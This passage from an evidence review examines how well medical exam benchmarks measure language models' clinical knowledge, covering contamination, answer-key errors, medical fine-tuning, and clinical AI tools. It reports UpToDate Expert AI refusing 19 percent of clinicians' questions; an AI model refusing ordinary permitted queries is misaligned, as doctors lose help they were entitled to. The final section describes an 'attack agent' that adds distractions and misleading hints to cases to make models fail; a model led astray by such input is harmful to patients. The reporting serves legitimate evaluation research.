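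Training on Brazilian material may explain Charcot's lead, but the results don't establish this. Voa Health does not disclose how Charcot works, and Charcot's lead over GPT-5 was not statistically significant. Charcot also got the pregnancy question wrong in four of five runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek, which scored lower overall, got it right.

The shared errors are a problem for anyone who wants to use one model to check another. If models made unrelated mistakes, seven or eight of them would almost never choose the same wrong option. A doctor who asked GPT-5 about the fluid around the lung and then asked Gemini for a second opinion would have received the same kind of wrong answer twice. Smaller models agreed with each other much less, but they too shared five of the nine flagged questions.

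### When the official answer is wrong

On the question about Indigenous communities, the provisional answer key gave D, but all ten models chose B, as did seven smaller models tested separately. The examining institute later changed the official answer to B.

da Silva and colleagues had scored the models on the provisional key. With the corrected one, every model's score rises by one percentage point, which puts Charcot at 98.0 percent and GPT-5 at 95.4 percent. The faulty key produced five of Charcot's 15 recorded errors over the five runs, but only five of GPT-4o-mini's 130. The better a model is, the larger the share of its remaining errors that may really belong to the examiners.

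Agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer key is wrong. The institute changed the answer to only one of the nine flagged questions. da Silva and colleagues sensibly recommend that human experts review such questions.

Examiners expect some questions to be flawed. *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance* explains that the Spanish medical exam includes ten reserve questions to replace any with misprints, ambiguous wording or no single correct answer. In January 2026 the examiners annulled six questions. Studies that use the final key exclude these, but doubtful answers may remain. García-Hidalgo and colleagues found that instructors agreed with the final key on 97 percent of the medical questions but only 88 percent of the psychology ones. Some of that disagreement must come from instructors' mistakes. If some also comes from disputable answers in the key, a model could score 100 percent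 in psychology only by reproducing the examiners' disputed choices.

### Equal totals, different gaps

Two models can miss the same number of questions for different reasons. Cognitive diagnostic modelling, a method from educational testing, uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate which subjects a candidate has mastered. Experts first record which subjects each question requires. The method then works out an ideal pattern for every possible combination of mastered subjects. In the simplest version, the ideal answer is right (1) if the candidate has mastered everything the question requires, and wrong (0) otherwise. The candidate's actual answers are compared with each ideal pattern:

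> distance = sum over all questions of |actual answer − ideal answer|

The method chooses the combination with the smallest distance as the diagnosis. For example, a test might have two neurology questions, two on liver disease and one that needs both subjects. Someone who has mastered only neurology should produce 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and someone who has mastered only liver disease should produce 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Both score two out of five. A model that produces 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 is at distance 1 from the neurology pattern, 2 from mastery of both subjects and 3 from the liver pattern. The method therefore classifies the model as having mastered only neurology and treats its correct liver answer as luck.

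Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained evaluation of large language models in medicine*, applied a weighted version of this method to 41 models. The test had 2,809 Chinese questions in 22 subjects, intended for students who had not yet taken the licensing examination. Three models had nearly equal totals of 67 to 68 percent: GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking with 1,914 correct answers, GLM-4-Air with 1,901 and MedGemma 27B with 1,890. Their assessed mastery differed in five subjects. GLM-4.1V had the highest total but had mastered only two of the five, while the other two models had mastered three each. A hospital that chose between them by total score could pick a model that is weaker in the department where it is needed.

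The results for individual subjects are harder to believe. According to the study, no model had mastered liver disorders or the subject that combines ECGs, hypertension and blood lipids. Yet all 41 had mastered cardiology, including Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model that was among the weakest tested. OpenAI's o1 answered 91 percent of all the questions correctly and still failed to master liver disorders. Such results may reflect how the method separates overlapping subjects more than what the models know. There were also only 15 questions on liver disorders, and three each on radiology and neuroscience. The study is good evidence that total scores hide differences, but a hospital should not use these results to rule out a model for liver patients.

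### Thin or outdated training text

Zheng and colleagues suggest that models may do worse in some subjects because they had too little training data or because the material is harder. Much of the evidence fits the first explanation, since models do worse in narrow specialties than in general medicine, and worse on local rules than on widely taught facts. In the Spanish study, even the best configuration missed 7 percent of the psychology paper, which had no image questions. But psychology was the hardest of the four papers for human candidates, so its questions may be more difficult.

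García-Hidalgo and colleagues tried to sort the errors by cause. They had Claude Opus label 253 wrong answers from four configurations, based on the models' explanations.

| Label | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Gap in knowledge | 39.1% |
| Faulty reasoning | 26.9% |
| Failure to separate two close options | 14.2% |
| Dependence on an image | 8.3% |
| Misreading of the case description | 5.1% |
| Flawed question or key | 4.7% |
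| Invented fact | 1.6% |

These labels are weak evidence. Claude Sonnet also labelled most of the errors, and its labels agreed only moderately with these (a kappa of 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). No clinician checked the results. Even a correct label of "gap in knowledge" would not show whether the model had seen too little text on the subject or had seen enough and failed to learn it.

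Some errors may also come from outdated training text. A model that learned from years of articles recommending one treatment might keep choosing it after a new guideline recommends another. The Spanish and Brazilian studies don't test this, because they don't record when the guidance behind each question last changed. A test would compare questions on recently changed guidelines with similar questions on stable ones, and check whether the wrong answers match the old advice. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether an error on a Brazilian guideline comes from old Brazilian text, foreign text or something else.

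There is even less evidence on calculations, such as working out a drug dose from a patient's weight. The Spanish study had no separate label for arithmetic errors, and none of the five questions described from the Brazilian study was mainly a calculation. In the American radiology examination, the five models averaged 82 percent on physics and 69 percent overall, but only nine questions were on physics, and not all physics questions involve calculations.

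The idea that training text covers the weak subjects too little is easier to test than the other explanations, at least for models that researchers can train themselves. If it is right, further training on the missing material should reduce errors in those subjects more than in others.

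## Do medical models do better than general-purpose ones?

Extra medical training usually improves a model's performance on medical questions, but the strongest general-purpose models still outscore most medical ones. Both can be true because developers tend to build medical models from open models that are smaller or older than the leading commercial systems. A study's result therefore depends heavily on which general-purpose model it uses for comparison.

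### Three ways to specialise a model

Developers can continue a model's original training on medical material, which can teach it facts and terms that are rare in general text. This can also damage the model's existing abilities, because it changes the internal numbers that store them. Specialists call this forgetting, and developers limit it by mixing in general data. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google built MedGemma from its general Gemma 3 models. Medical images and their captions made up about 12 percent of the data in the continued training. The team added no purely medical text, because Gemma's original training text was already large and broad.

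A developer can also fine-tune a model on questions with good answers. For MedGemma, a larger model answered the training questions of MedQA, MedMCQA and several other sets, plus about 200,000 new questions that Gemini wrote from MedQA examples. MedGemma then learned to imitate the answers. This teaches a model to apply medical knowledge to exam questions, but some of the improvement may come from exam practice that is of little use elsewhere.

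Some developers then train the model on preferences, using pairs of answers in which one is marked as better and adjusting the model to produce answers like that one. The result depends on who marked the answers. Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, point out that the preference data for Med42 v2, a medical model, came from general collections. Those data may reflect ordinary users' preferences more than clinicians' needs.

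Retrieval adds documents to the question without changing the model. The documents can be newer than the model's training text, but irrelevant passages can make its answers worse. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues gave two models excerpts from American, European and World Health Organization guidelines to use in answering 63 open questions about HIV. Both models' scores for comprehension, reasoning and knowledge fell slightly. When asked which cells HIV mainly infects, one model replied that the excerpts did not contain the information.

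The team then left out every question on which a model had responded that the guidelines lacked the answer. On the remaining questions, retrieval helped Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model, with patient cases but hurt it on basic facts. MedGemma 27B improved on simple patient cases but got worse on basic facts and complex cases. Retrieval did not help consistently, even with the most obvious search failures removed. Because the test used a small library of guidelines, its results are weak evidence about commercial tools that search much more of the literature.

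### Medical models against their own base models

The most direct test of whether medical training helps is to compare a medical model with the general-purpose model it was built from. Sellergren and colleagues report this comparison for MedGemma and its base model, Gemma 3, in two sizes, 4 billion and 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B |
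|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 52.4% | 64.1% | 74.9% | 86.2% |
| MedMCQA | 45.7% | 55.7% | 62.6% | 72.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text | 11.6% | 14.2% | 15.7% | 25.7% |

MedGemma scores higher in every row. However, its 27B scores come from a text-only version that used extra computation when answering, so medical training may not account for the whole gain at that size. The comparison is cleaner at 4B, where the gain was 11.7 points on MedQA, whose training set was included in MedGemma's training, but only 2.6 points on MedXpertQA, which Google kept out of training. Training on MedQA questions could explain the difference, but MedXpertQA is also so hard that both 4B models scored close to the 10 percent expected from guessing, which left little chance to see an improvement.

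Physicians who rated free-text answers to medical questions found inaccuracies in 18.5 percent of answers from Gemma 3 4B and 15.4 percent of those from MedGemma 4B. MedGemma's improvement was small, but it scored only slightly lower than Gemma on general tests.

*Medmarks* extends the comparison to six medical models. It uses a win rate, which summarises how a model compares with the others across 19 tests that a program can mark.

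| Medical model | Its win rate | Base model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 0.378 | 0.321 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.376 | 0.321 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.502 | 0.461 |
| AntAngelMed 100B | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | 0.552 | 0.500 |
| Baichuan-M3 235B | 0.598 | 0.603 |

*Medmarks* concludes that medical training helps. The evidence is solid for MedGemma and weaker for the others. Another table in the paper gives win rates of 0.489 for AntAngelMed and 0.487 for its base model, which would be almost no gain. Baichuan-M2 reasons before answering and its base model does not, so its improvement may come mostly from reasoning rather than medical training.

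Baichuan-M3 scored slightly lower than its base model on these tests but better on open-ended tasks, with a win rate of 0.568 against 0.516. Other language models graded the open-ended tasks, which makes that result less certain. Still, it suggests that tests with fixed answers can fail to measure some of what medical training adds.

### What the extra training teaches

Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?*, tested whether training on a specialty's questions helps most in that specialty. They sorted about 24,000 questions from MedQA and MedMCQA into 15 specialties, then fine-tuned eight small open models on one specialty at a time. They tested each fine-tuned model in six specialties. The average results for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows.

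| Training | Average accuracy over the six specialties |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| Questions from the specialty being tested | 71.3% |
| Questions from one other specialty | 71.6% |
| Questions from all six specialties | 75.1% |

Fine-tuning on medical questions raised scores by about six points, whether or not the questions came from the specialty being tested. The model trained on infectious disease questions did worse on infectious diseases than the models trained on other specialties. Yan and colleagues infer that this kind of fine-tuning mostly shifts a model towards medical language and adds little medical knowledge.

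The neurology-trained model did best in neurology, according to the paper's table, although the paper also states that no specialty's best score came from the model trained on that specialty's questions. Such rankings mean little. In cardiology, the neurology-trained model beat the cardiology-trained one by 0.6 points, about half a question on a test of 80.

The experiment shows that a higher score after fine-tuning is poor evidence that a model has learned a specialty. It does not rule out that models lack specialist material, because a few thousand exam questions contain far less information than a specialty's textbooks and journals, and the team used a light training method that leaves the original model mostly unchanged.

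Training on local material might help more, because models often get questions about national rules wrong. For *PeruMedQA*, Carrillo-Larco, Lovón Melgarejo and colleagues (2025) collected 8,380 questions from the examinations that Peruvian doctors take to enter specialty and subspecialty training. They fine-tuned MedGemma 4B on the questions from 2018 to 2024 and held back the 1,400 questions from 2025. They report that the fine-tuned model rivalled a 70-billion-parameter medical model on various examinations.

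That comparison relies on exam papers the model had already trained on. The model's accuracy was 70.7 percent on the earlier papers but 53.6 percent on the 2025 papers. In pathology, anaesthesiology, general surgery and chest surgery, fine-tuning appeared to add 25 percentage points on the earlier papers. On the 2025 papers in those fields, the original model answered 224 of 500 questions correctly and the fine-tuned model answered 272, a gain of just under 10 points.

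Ten points is still a useful gain for a model small enough to run on a good home computer. But OctoMed-7B, a slightly larger medical model that reasons before answering, scored 77 percent on the 2025 exam papers without fine-tuning on Peruvian material, and MedGemma 27B scored 80 percent. Choosing a better model raised scores more than local fine-tuning did. Carrillo-Larco and colleagues tested no general-purpose models, so their results cannot show whether one would have done as well as the medical models.

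### Medical models against the strongest general ones

The HIV study compared models from different families. GPT-4o graded their answers from 0 to 5 against expert-approved answers. These are the scores for seven of the ten models.

| Model | Type | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General | 4.49 | 4.03 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 4.43 | 3.98 |
| MedGemma 27B | Medical | 4.38 | 3.87 |
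| Llama 3.3 70B | General | 4.21 | 3.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | General | 3.94 | 3.51 |
| Med42 v2 70B | Medical | 3.90 | 3.45 |
| Meditron 3 70B | Medical | 3.90 | 3.40 |

Two of the three medical models scored below Llama 3.3, a general model of the same size. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of medical training because the models also differ in generation, amount of training and overall ability, and Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues warn against concluding from it that medical training is wasted effort. Comparing MedGemma with Gemma 3 comes closest to isolating the effect, since they share a design and a size, and MedGemma scored clearly higher. Med42 also failed to answer several questions, which lowered its average but may have nothing to do with its medical knowledge.

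GPT-4o's grades are only roughly reliable. Four clinicians checked nine of the answers and ranked them much as GPT-4o had, but GPT-4o's safety ratings were on average 1.22 points higher than the clinicians'.

The leading general models keep their advantage on larger tests. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest win rate in *Medmarks*, at 0.663, compared with 0.598 for the best medical model. On MedQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93.9 percent, almost eight percentage points more than MedGemma 27B. A hospital might still choose the smaller medical model so that it can run the model on its own computers, keep patient data on site and prevent the version from changing.

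Medical images are the main exception. Sellergren and colleagues report that MedGemma 4B classified 64.9 percent of retina photographs correctly, compared with 27.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On microscope images of tissue, the scores were 69.8 and 42.7 percent. Gemini did better on skin conditions, with 81.0 percent against 71.8. MedGemma had trained on other images from the same collections, which gave it an advantage. But it also beat Gemini on a set of chest X-rays from outside its training data, scoring 48.1 against 37.0 on a measure that penalises both missed findings and false alarms.

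This fits general models' weakness on image questions in specialist examinations. Pictures of diseased retinas are probably much rarer in general training data than written descriptions of them, so medical training can add more for images than for text. General models released since these tests may have narrowed the gap.

### Clinical AI tools against general-purpose models

Doctors rarely use models like MedGemma directly, but many use clinical AI tools, whose makers promise better answers through medical training or retrieval. Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, compared two of these tools with three general-purpose models in *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (*Nature Medicine*, June 12, 2026). The clinical tools were OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, an LLM tool from a company long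 known for its clinical reference work. The general-purpose models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The journal's *Peer Review File* contains the reviewers' criticisms and the authors' replies.

On 500 MedQA questions, Gemini scored 97.4 percent, OpenEvidence 89.6 percent and UpToDate 88.4 percent. Gemini answered 39 more questions correctly than OpenEvidence, a gap too large to attribute to chance in which questions the team sampled. The 95 percent Wilson confidence intervals are 95.6 to 98.5 percent for Gemini and 86.6 to 92.0 percent for OpenEvidence.

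The team also used 500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI created, with rubrics written by doctors. GPT-5.2 scored highest. The three general-purpose models graded the answers, including their own, by majority vote.

The most informative part of the study used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone had typed into the hospital's own GPT-based assistant while caring for patients. Twelve clinicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them, with three scoring each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The team included Google's AI Overview, the free summary that appears above search results, for comparison.

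| System | Mean rating (1–4) | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% |

The clinicians often disagreed about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, was only 0.10 to 0.20. Most disagreements were by a single point, but that is a sizeable difference on a four-point scale. Even so, each of the 12 clinicians gave the three general-purpose models higher average ratings than both clinical tools. The overall ranking is therefore fairly secure, even though individual ratings are very unreliable.

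UpToDate's low average may depend on how the raters scored refusals. If each refusal received the lowest mark, its average on the questions it answered would be (3.17 − 0.19)/0.81, or about 3.7, level with the best general model. Refusing a fifth of questions makes a tool less useful, but that is a different problem from giving poor answers.

OpenEvidence's lowest score was for clarity, at 2.84. Poor communication was only part of its weakness, although Vishwanath and colleagues infer from this score that the problem was communication and not knowledge. If the overall rating is a simple average of the four scores, OpenEvidence averaged 3.37 on the other three, still lower than any general-purpose model's overall rating. In optional comments on low-scoring answers, raters also noted missing safety-critical information 12 times for OpenEvidence and two to four times for each general-purpose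 model. They noted factual errors four times for OpenEvidence and three times each for GPT-5.2 and Claude.

The study found no significant difference between systems in harmful content or hallucinations. This is weak evidence that they are equally safe, because such answers seem to have been too rare for a test to have had much chance of detecting a difference. The test statistic for hallucinations, 5.00, is what the calculation gives if just one of the 600 answers counts as a hallucination.

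### The reviewers' objections and the authors' replies

The version first submitted to *Nature Medicine* was considerably weaker. It had no ratings by clinicians, and a single OpenAI model graded the answers to OpenAI's benchmark, on which another OpenAI model came first. One reviewer called this "epistemic circularity" and wrote that incremental revision alone could not resolve the study's main problems. In response, the authors added the clinicians' questions and replaced the single judge with a panel of three models. They also removed a statistical comparison between the two tools as a group and the three models as a group, along with claims about how many doctors use the tools.

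After a second round of criticism, they agreed that the clinicians' ratings should be the main evidence and HealthBench supplementary. The panel reduced the risk that one company's model would favour its own style, but it could still favour the style that general-purpose models share.

Both reviewers also raised the possibility of contamination. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general-purpose models may have been trained on their questions. The ranking was similar on the clinicians' questions, which had never been public. Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, although it could still have widened the gap on MedQA.

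Another problem is that the systems were tested at different times. OpenEvidence answered the public questions in September 2025 and UpToDate in November. During the revision, the team replaced its original general-purpose models with newer versions, which it tested in February 2026. This gave the general-purpose models an advantage of three to five months on MedQA. The comparison on the clinicians' questions is fairer because all the systems answered them in February.

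The researchers also had to type questions into the clinical tools' web pages, because those tools offered no API, while they queried the general-purpose models through the API with web search switched on. Wang, Baumann and colleagues found a 3.4-point advantage for the API. An advantage that large would explain almost half of the gap between Gemini and OpenEvidence on MedQA.

A reviewer suggested matching the length or format of the answers. The authors declined, arguing that layout and length are part of what a clinician gets from each product. They also acknowledged that they had not compared the systems' speed or citation quality. The lack of a citation comparison matters because references are a main reason to choose a clinical tool. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital, says that OpenEvidence gives better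 answers than the general models, partly because it supplies references.

### The companies respond

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. Its cofounder Daniel Nadler accused the researchers of "naked intellectual dishonesty" for using benchmarks with an obvious contamination problem. The company also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the authors had asked for access to its system to power a competing product at their hospital and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, one of the authors, told Spichak that the team stood by the study and had disclosed relevant interests as the journal and their institution required, but declined to comment further.

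If the company's account is right, readers should have known about the request. The request would not explain why 12 clinicians who could not see the systems' names preferred the same three, but it could have affected earlier choices, such as which questions to use. Those questions came from people who had chosen to ask a GPT-based assistant, so they may suit such an assistant.

UpToDate objected that the sample was small, that nobody else could reproduce the study, and that it lacked a rigorous clinical standard for a correct answer. The researchers had published their scoring guide and some sample questions but not the full set. Keeping the questions private protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking them. An independent body could hold the questions and run the test for everyone.

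Two outside experts, Marzyeh Ghassemi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Adam Rodman of the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, found the clinicians' questions the most convincing part of the study. Ghassemi added that such ratings favour general-purpose models because they are more fluent and conversational. Rodman uses OpenEvidence to look up something simple, such as a drug dose, and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a difficult case. An average over 100 mixed questions would not show whether each kind of system is better suited to different tasks.

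A later preprint found that OpenEvidence outperformed general-purpose models. None of its authors works for the company, but according to Spichak, OpenEvidence helped design and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who rated the answers. The raters did not know which system they were judging, which protects against some kinds of bias but not against a choice of questions that favours one product. This result deserves at least as much caution as the one the company wants retracted.

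In September 2026, OpenEvidence reported scoring 100 percent on MedQA, a benchmark whose use it had criticised that summer. If the figure covers all 1,273 test questions, the system matched the official key on every one, including the 108 that Freyer and colleagues flagged as possibly missing a picture and any for which the key is wrong. A tool that searches for documents might also find published copies of the questions. A perfect score on a public test therefore doesn't show how OpenEvidence compares with its rivals on unpublished questions.

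### What a fair comparison must hold constant

Whether medical training works and which product a doctor should use are separate questions that need different tests. To measure the effect of training, researchers should compare a medical model with its base model, allow both the same amount of reasoning, and use questions that neither has seen. To measure the effect of retrieval, they should run the same model with and without search. Only the companies behind OpenEvidence and UpToDate can run this retrieval test on their products, unless they give outsiders access.

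A comparison of products should let the systems differ in the ways that users will notice, including layout and length, so Vishwanath and colleagues were right to leave the answers unaltered. But a comparison should also test every system in the same week, in the form its users will have. That form is the ordinary chat page of a general-purpose model for an individual doctor and, realistically, the API for a hospital that builds its own assistant. The researchers should decide in advance how to score refusals, and someone who sells none of the products should pay the raters.

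None of the comparisons described here meets all these conditions. Even one that did would soon need repeating, because the companies keep changing their systems. Selanikio wants a permanent program that tests medical tools against both general models and each other.

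## Does a high score show medical knowledge or skill at the test?

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. For a medical examination, that means medical knowledge and skill in applying it to patients. A language model could score well without either. Its training data may have included the question and answer, or it may work out the answer from the options or respond to familiar phrases without understanding the case.

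Researchers test these explanations by altering whatever the shortcut would depend on. If the score falls, the shortcut may have contributed to the original score. But some alterations also make a question harder for a candidate who knows the subject, so a fall of 30 points doesn't mean the shortcut accounted for all 30.

### Has the model seen the questions before?

Most companies do not disclose their training data, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs that a model was trained on the test questions. In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed twelve models only the four options of a question and asked them to write the question. They used 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, a set of cases for American board preparation. Claude Sonnet 5, which was not among the twelve, judged whether each attempt matched the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus rebuilt 26.8 percent of the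 questions, GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9 percent and Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, 9.3 percent.

A model can infer much of a question from its answer options, so a successful reconstruction doesn't prove that it remembered the question. For example, anyone with medical training would guess from the five options of the earlier Lambert–Eaton item that it described a patient with weak muscles. Two independent runs of Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 120 successful reconstructions. Both rated 107 as inferable from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and neither found one that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. This check is weak because the models had been told to leave patient details out of their reconstructions.

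In a second, more convincing check, the researchers gave each model the first half of each of 180 questions and asked for the rest. The models came close to the original wording in 10 of 2,160 attempts when the prompt named the dataset and asked for the exact text, and in four when it did not.

The models correctly answered 88.4 percent of the questions they could rebuild and 81.0 percent of those they could not. Their average on all the questions was 82.3 percent, so leaving out every question that a model could rebuild would lower its score by only 1.3 points on average. That difference may not come from memory, because questions that are easy to answer are also easier to rebuild. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, those that could rebuild it were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly.

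The method can miss some contamination, because a model might have memorised the answer to a question without being able to produce the question from its options. Examinations held after a model's release avoid this problem. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, answered nearly every question on Spain's January 2026 medical examination correctly. It can't have memorised that paper, although new papers often test old facts in familiar ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro's high score on the newly written sleep medicine questions also suggests that a model can do well without having memorised the questions.

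Heavy exposure to a test inflates scores. In the Peruvian experiment described earlier, the apparent gain from training on past exam papers shrank by more than half on a new one. Contamination is therefore a serious concern for small models trained on exam questions, and for any score on a public test that has no private or newer counterpart.

Faulty answer keys also help test for memorisation, because a model that has memorised the published answers should repeat their mistakes. In the full study, which also included PubMedQA, all twelve models missed the same 107 questions. On 94 of these, at least eight models agreed on the same unofficial answer, and an AI audit found the official answer doubtful in 59 of the 94. On those questions, at least, the models were not reproducing a memorised key. OpenEvidence reported a perfect MedQA score, which would require matching the key on 12 questions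 that all twelve of these models missed.

Some methods for detecting contamination give false positives. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, used a quiz in which a model must pick out a question's original wording from altered versions. For Llama 3.3 70B, this method estimated contamination at about 18 percent on exams from 2015 and between 13.5 and 18 percent on exams from 2026. Meta released the model in December 2024, before the 2026 exams. Unless the examiners reused old questions, the 2026 estimate must be a false positive, so the similar estimate for 2015 is not evidence of contamination.

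### What the options give away

Nananukul and Kejriwal also asked the same 2,576 questions without the answer options. Claude Sonnet 5 compared each free-text answer with the official one. Average accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 percent. GPT-5.6 Luna did best without options and had the smallest drop, from 89.8 to 65.9 percent.

They conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score measures the ability to use the options. This ability does contribute to the 31-point fall, but so do several other things, including blind guessing. Correcting for guessing lowers the four-option score from 82.3 to 76.4 percent, which accounts for about six of the 31 points.

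Scores may also have fallen without answer options because the researchers kept every question, including some that make no sense without them. One MedMCQA question asks for "the true statement" about a child's molar, and many statements about a molar are true. Scores fell by an average of 36 points on MedMCQA, compared with 29 on MedQA, where most questions describe a patient. Other questions may have more than one reasonable answer. A model that names a sensible next test gets no credit if the answer key lists a different one.

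The only human check on the grading came from a veterinarian, who reviewed 50 of Claude's verdicts and agreed with 49, including all 25 rejections. Because the sample was so small, as many as one in nine of Claude's rejections overall could still be wrong.

The amount of reasoning may also have differed between the two formats. Qwen 3.5 9B used its reasoning mode when given the answer options, and averaged about 5,700 tokens per question, including the prompt, compared with about 530 without the options. Its score fell by 36.8 points without them, one of the largest drops, and less reasoning may be part of the cause.

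MedQA is the fairest benchmark for testing a model without answer options, because well-written questions of its kind should pass NBME's check that they can be answered with the options covered. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 94.7 percent on MedQA with the options and 76.5 percent without them. The 18-point gap is too large to ignore, but a model that correctly answers three-quarters of the questions without options plainly knows a lot of medicine.

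The two medical models lost the most, with MedGemma 4B falling by 40.0 points and MedGemma 27B by 37.6. A likely reason is that Google fine-tuned MedGemma on training questions from MedQA and MedMCQA. MedGemma 4B fell by 42 points on MedQA and 40 on MedMCQA but by only 28 on MedBullets, which is close to the average for all models. If the fine-tuning explains this difference, part of MedGemma's advantage over its base model on MedQA and MedMCQA is skill at the test.

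### The Polish examinations, altered

Removing the options is a blunt test because it changes both the task and the grading. Lasik and colleagues made smaller changes. They altered 26,000 questions from a collection of about 38,000, each in one of four ways, and tested 21 models whose weights anyone can download.

The simplest change replaces the correct option with "None of the answers is correct". In the Lambert–Eaton item, this phrase would replace option C. A candidate who recognises the disease should notice that it is missing from the options, while one who looks for the best match might choose myasthenia gravis.

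Two further changes affect questions with several correct parts. Polish papers often list numbered statements and offer combinations of them as options, or include options such as "C and D are correct". Lasik and colleagues removed these combinations, so the model had to identify every correct statement or answer on its own. The fourth change turns a question into an open-ended one.

The table shows four models' accuracy on the national specialty examination before and after the first three changes. The anaesthesiology and cardiology papers discussed earlier came from this examination.

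| Change | Qwen3.5-122B | Llama 3.3 70B | MedGemma 27B | MediPhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option replaced with "None of the answers is correct" | 74.2 → 39.1% | 60.9 → 8.7% | 54.0 → 7.3% | 30.2 → 58.6% |
| Model must name every correct answer | 71.5 → 43.3% | 62.5 → 43.3% | 55.4 → 14.6% | 49.4 → 17.9% |
| Model must list every true statement | 66.6 → 39.7% | 54.7 → 28.4% | 44.0 → 14.3% | 27.4 → 8.3% |

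In the first row, Llama and MedGemma scored well below the 20 percent expected from picking one of five options at random. Both models almost always chose a wrong answer over the statement that none was right. This would be dangerous in a clinic, where the list of diagnoses a doctor types in may not include the correct one.

It is less clear that these models lacked the knowledge. They may have learned from thousands of exam questions that one of the listed answers is always right. Some of the remaining options may also be defensible, since a wrong option in a single-best-answer question only has to be worse than the correct one. By contrast, the score of MediPhi, a small medical model, nearly doubled, but only in Polish. "None of the answers is correct" is the right answer to every question in this group, so a model that always chose it would score 100 percent without knowing any medicine.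 Lasik and colleagues attribute MediPhi's gain to a preference for this option. Adding questions for which it is wrong would have exposed the preference.

The other two changes make the task harder even for a model that never relied on the options. Suppose a question has five statements and a model judges each one correctly 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. It will get all five right in 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of cases. It would do better if it could choose from listed combinations, because it could be unsure about one statement and still find the only combination that fits the rest. A model that judged 83 percent of single statements correctly would score about 40 percent on five-statement questions.

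On the open questions, Qwen3.5-122B again did best, averaging 63.1 percent across the examinations. DeepSeek V4 Pro graded these answers and seems to have been too lenient. In a sample of 743 answers from four other models, it accepted 270, while medical experts accepted 220.

Test design can make a model appear to know less than it does, as well as more. Lasik and colleagues found that models tended towards the sample answer included in an earlier prompt for the unaltered Polish questions. When they simplified the prompt and restricted replies to valid letters, Meditron3-70B's average score rose from 16.8 to 55.8 percent, so the first score was a very poor measure of its medical knowledge.

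### Missing images and rewritten cases

One check for questions with pictures is to remove the picture or replace it with another. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) describes tests of leading models that did this, and others that reordered or replaced the answer options. The models could often guess the right answer with key information missing, but small edits to the prompt could change their answers. They also wrote convincing explanations based on flawed reasoning.

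The patient's history may be enough to answer a question correctly without its image, so a model that does this is not necessarily cheating. If the history is enough, the question is flawed, because it is supposed to test image reading but doesn't. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* supports this view with a clinician-guided review, which found that popular medical benchmarks vary widely in what they measure.

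Swapping the image is more revealing, because a model that relies on it should then change its answer. In the Japanese radiology study described earlier, Gemini 3 Pro lost three times as many correct answers as GPT-5.1 after the swap. Most of GPT-5.1's score depended little on the images.

Topol (2026), one of the researchers who ran the stress tests, announced their publication in *Nature Medicine* on June 26, 2026, and wrote that the models are "not ready". The announcement names GPT-5, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which were out of date by then. Claude 3.5 was about two years old. The verdict may still hold for newer models, but these results can't establish that.

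*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes an automated "attack agent" that keeps the medical content of a written case and changes the story around it. Models with high scores on MedQA did much worse when the agent altered the questions. The researchers then used 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, on which even the best model, OpenAI's o3, had scored only 42 percent before any changes. Where a model had met one of the doctors' criteria, such as sending the patient to an emergency department, the agent tried to make the model fail that criterion by adding distracting stories, misleading hints or physiologically impossible details to the case. All six models tested this way proved fragile.

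An attack of this kind shows that failures exist and are easy to find, but not how often they would happen in ordinary use, because the agent chooses its changes to cause failures. Applying the same fixed set of changes to every model gives a better idea of the rate.

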